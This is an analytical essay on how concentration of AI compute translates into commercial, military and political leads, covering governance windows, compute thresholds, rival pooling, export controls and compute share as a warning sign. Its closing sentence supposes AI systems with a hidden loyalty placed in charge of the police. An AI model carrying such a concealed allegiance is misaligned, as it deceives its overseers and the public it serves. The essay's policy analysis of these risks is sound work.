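Gundlach and colleagues draw the opposite political conclusion from diminishing returns. They argue that if models trained on small budgets approach the best ones, money won't buy a lasting advantage, strong AI may become as common as computers, and power will probably disperse to individuals. In *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, Murray reports that one of them, Jayson Lynch, advises companies to treat scale as a short-term strategy and ask what they can build on it before its advantage fades.

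Before that happens, there may be a "governance window" in which a few large developers are far ahead of everyone else. During this window, regulators have only a few companies to watch, and trusted organisations can learn to handle powerful models safely before everyone has them. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a safe organisation might invest heavily to reach dangerous abilities early, so that it has more time to study them. But they also warn that small groups can accumulate power and influence while the window is open. Once it closes, individuals may be able to use AI to design biological weapons.

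A rule that applies above a fixed amount of training compute gets weaker during this period. According to Gundlach and colleagues, American rules focus on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and European rules on 10^25. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, as in their calculation, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in just over two years, well below the American threshold and at the edge of the European one. The model would be as dangerous as before, but many more developers could train it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest regulating data, algorithms and research breakthroughs as well, or greatly increasing the capacity to monitor AI systems.

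The main weakness of the dispersal argument is that power may become concentrated before the models converge. A group that used the window to capture a government or buy up essential suppliers wouldn't lose its position when diminishing returns let small developers catch up. Gundlach and colleagues can answer that the window is also when regulation is easiest, because there are so few companies to regulate. That is true, but it helps only if regulators act during those years, when those companies are most influential.

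It is also unclear whether dispersal would make the world safer. Fogelson and colleagues point out that this depends on the kind of threat. If one badly behaved system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the worst of many thousands of models matters most, and every new developer adds risk. If well-behaved systems can combine to defend against bad ones, the average model matters more, and dispersal may protect people.

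### Different answers in different sectors

Fogelson and colleagues expect concentration in some sectors and diffusion in others, depending on whether the measure that matters in each sector has a ceiling. Where there is no ceiling, the owners of the most compute could set terms of use, refuse uses they find harmful or merely inconvenient, and charge high prices.

The effect of export controls also depends on whether an ability has a ceiling. Restricting a rival's compute can keep a gap open in an ability without a ceiling, but it only delays the rival in an ability with one, provided that the rival still benefits from better chips and algorithms. Controls could therefore preserve a government's advantage in long research projects without permanently preventing a rival from gaining a basic hacking ability.

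Judging leads sector by sector has two problems. The first is that a lead in one sector can help produce a lead in another. Profits from coding agents can pay for chips, which can then be used to advance weapons research or persuasion. The second is that an analyst could wait for the result and then choose whichever measure makes the theory look right. Fogelson and colleagues partly address this by asking analysts to decide what people value in a sector before looking at whether the gap is closing. The first problem remains, but moving a lead to another sector takes time, others can obstruct it, and the four questions apply to that task too.

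If the sectors differ, a single number for the lead is of little use to a government. The government needs to know which abilities its rivals could use against it and how long they would take to put each one to use.

### The three cases through the whole chain

The table collects the results for a leader with 60% of compute. Unless noted otherwise, it compares the leader with one rival.

| Measure | Assumption | Case A | Case B | Case C |
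|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio | 60% against 40%, 20% or 5% | 1.5 | 3 | 12 |
| Cut in reducible loss | α = 0.155 | 6% | 16% | 32% |
| Lead on the ECI | 3 points per doubling | 1.8 points | 4.8 points | 10.8 points |
| Ratio of time horizons | exponent of 0.454 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Chance of beating one rival | exponent from 0.55 to 1.3 | 56–63% | 65–81% | 80–96% |
| Chance of beating all rivals at once | same exponents | 56–63% | 48–68% | 33–76% |
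| Ratio of copies | equally large models | 1.5 | 3 | 12 |
| Lag | effective compute grows 12-fold a year | 2 months | 5 months | 12 months |

The rows describe the same advantage in different ways, so they can't be added up. A leader also can't achieve every row at once, because if it uses all its compute to run copies, it has none left for training. The win chances are the least certain because they come from board games.

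In case A, the leader has a commercial edge that shows up over many similar contracts. A little over half the time, it also has an ability that its rival lacks, which it keeps to itself for about two months. That would be long enough for a quick cyberattack on a badly defended target, but far too short to re-equip an army. A foreign government that knew the numbers would have little reason to give in to the leader, because it could buy nearly the same AI from the rival.

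Case B would support commercial leadership wherever buyers insist on the best model, and that commercial lead could outlast the technical one if customers found it hard to switch. Case B also gives the leader some influence over countries without their own developers, but only if both rivals refuse to supply them. If a country can get a five-month-old model from another supplier, losing access to the leader's model will seldom hurt it enough to change its policy on a matter it cares about.

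In case C, the leader is a year ahead, can run twelve times as many copies, and usually has three or four abilities that any one rival lacks. This is the only case in which a state might plausibly gain a serious military or intelligence advantage over another. It would have to finish using the advantage within the year, in a field limited by software rather than by factories or troops, and its eight rivals would have to stay divided. Even then, the advantage would be temporary unless the leader had feedback strong enough to widen the gap or a way to stop the others from getting chips.

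The leader could have a dangerous advantage over its own country's institutions in any of the three cases. Whether it does depends on who inside the organisation controls the models, how deeply the state relies on them, and whether anyone else has comparable systems ready to use. A company with 10% of the world's compute could be more dangerous in this respect than one with 60% that publishes what its models can do and gives independent bodies early access.

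### Rivals who pool their chips

A share of compute doesn't show whether the rivals will combine. If two of the eight rivals in case C pool their chips, the ratio falls from 12 to 6. If four do, it falls to 3, the same as in case B, and if all eight do, it falls to 1.5.

Pooling has drawbacks, because developers have to agree on one model and chips in distant data centres exchange data slowly. If the eight rivals lost 30% of their combined compute to these problems, the ratio would be 2.1 and the lag just under four months, still much better than a year. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes methods that need less communication between sites, which should make such alliances easier. But it predicts that the largest companies will quickly adopt any useful method and stay ahead because they have more chips.

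Kokotajlo gave two reasons to doubt that coalitions will restrain a leader. The first is that AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face, so sharing it is harder than organising a trade embargo. This reason is weaker for chips than for ideas, since rivals can pool chips under a contract. The second is that a successful coalition is in effect another project, which could gain a decisive advantage of its own. That possibility is a good reason not to assume that pooling makes everyone safe.

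Countries can also change a lead without gaining chips, by pooling the ones they have in a single project. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo later founded, gives the United States 75% of advanced AI chips and China 15%, as Pilz and colleagues do, but in its 2025 scenario China is only three to six months behind through 2028. China puts two-thirds of its chips, or 10% of the world's, into one national project, while the largest American project has 15% to 20%. The ratio between the two projects is 1.5 to 2, compared with 5 between the countries' total shares, and the lag formula gives a lead of two to just over three months. If the United States pooled its entire 75%, the ratio would be 7.5 and the lead nearly ten months.

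### The power to withhold chips

An actor that can cut off other people's chips has power over them even if its own models are mediocre, and a table of compute shares doesn't show this power. TSMC develops no leading AI model, but it makes nearly all of the leading chips. The AI Futures Project explains that TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, has managed to build.

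Withholding chips works slowly, because the rival keeps the ones it has. Suppose the leader in case A quadruples its compute every year while its rival can't add any. The ratio of their compute reaches 3, as in case B, after six months and 12, as in case C, after eighteen. The leader could turn a two-month lead into a very large one without improving its methods. But eighteen months is long enough for the rival to smuggle chips, rent them abroad, build its own or retaliate.

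People who want strict controls think these responses are manageable. The AI Futures Project thinks enforcement will determine whether the American lead shrinks to almost nothing by 2030 or lasts until 2035 or beyond. In a post on what AI leadership might look like in 2028, Anthropic calls the controls incredibly successful and attributes Chinese developers' remaining strength to talent, loopholes and distillation. Anthropic competes with those developers, so it has a commercial interest in the policy.

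Companies can withhold compute from one another, too. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. If Anthropic had added only Colossus 1 to the compute it used at the end of 2025, losing that data centre would have set it back by about a month. That is a small loss for a company growing so fast, but a supplier that also builds competing models could end the lease when the loss would do the most harm.

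### Chips that their owner can't redirect

An actor's share of compute can include compute that it isn't free to use as it likes. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, allowing for installation time. If Google had given all of them to DeepMind, DeepMind would have had 2.3 times as much compute as OpenAI, enough for a four-month lead. But that would have meant breaking contracts with Google's cloud customers and damaging the advertising business that pays for the chips.

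A government usually has even less control over the compute within its borders. Most of America's share belongs to private companies that compete with one another and serve customers worldwide. In an emergency the government might requisition some of it, but it would need legal authority, cooperative engineers and a model to run. Until it has all three, the national share measures a potential that the country's leaders can't yet direct.

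Sometimes an actor benefits from compute that it doesn't control. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI thinks that counting that compute would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%. OpenAI gets some of the revenue, but it couldn't switch those chips to a secret training run.

### Compute share as a warning sign

Compute is worth watching because outsiders can estimate it more easily than secret algorithms or intentions. An observer can calculate how much compute a leader would need from how long its lead has to last. If the leader needs to be the only one with an ability for T months, and everyone's effective compute grows by a factor of g a year, it needs at least k = g^(T/12) times as much compute as each rival. Against n equal rivals, that is a share of at least k/(k + n) of the total. The table uses g = 12.

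| Time the leader needs | Ratio needed | Share against one rival | Against two | Against eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 | 65% | 48% | 19% |
| 6 months | 3.5 | 78% | 63% | 30% |
| 12 months | 12 | 92% | 86% | 60% |

No single share of compute marks the point at which a lead matters politically. A leader with 30% could be six months ahead of eight separate rivals, while a leader with 60% is only two months ahead of a single rival. If the rivals are likely to pool their chips, the column for one rival applies. A 51% share against 49% gives a lead of about six days, which could matter only if the leader had just crossed an important threshold and could finish what it wanted to do within the week.

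An observer should first check whether one actor holds the whole share. Epoch AI's count gives five hyperscalers a combined 71%, but treating that as a single actor's share would raise a false alarm because they compete with one another. A list of compute owners would also miss OpenAI, which probably used the most compute of any developer in 2025.

Epoch AI's estimates may be too rough to justify raising an alarm. If OpenAI is at the top of its 90% interval and Google DeepMind is at the bottom, OpenAI has 2.2 times as much compute and a lead of almost four months. If the positions are reversed, OpenAI is more than three months behind. An observer can't detect a three-month lead from these figures, and would learn more from changes in the compute ratio over several quarters or from power bills and construction sites.

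The share of compute is most useful alongside measurements of how the chips are used. If compute suddenly shifted from serving customers to training or internal agents, that would be a stronger warning than a gradual rise in the total. A growing delay between a model's first internal use and its release would also be a stronger warning, especially if only a few people had access to the model. Tests on specific dangerous tasks can show whether the leader has crossed a threshold that its rivals haven't. To assess a lead over other countries, an observer also needs to know how quickly rivals could pool chips or find new suppliers. That matters less for a lead over citizens, which depends more on which government systems run on the leader's models and who can change those models' instructions.

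Even careful monitoring of compute would miss some dangers. A developer might find a much better algorithm and keep it secret, or a government might quietly merge several companies' projects, as China does in the AI Futures Project's scenario. A president could also put AI systems with a hidden loyalty in charge of the police, using an ordinary model and too few chips to change anyone's share of computing power.
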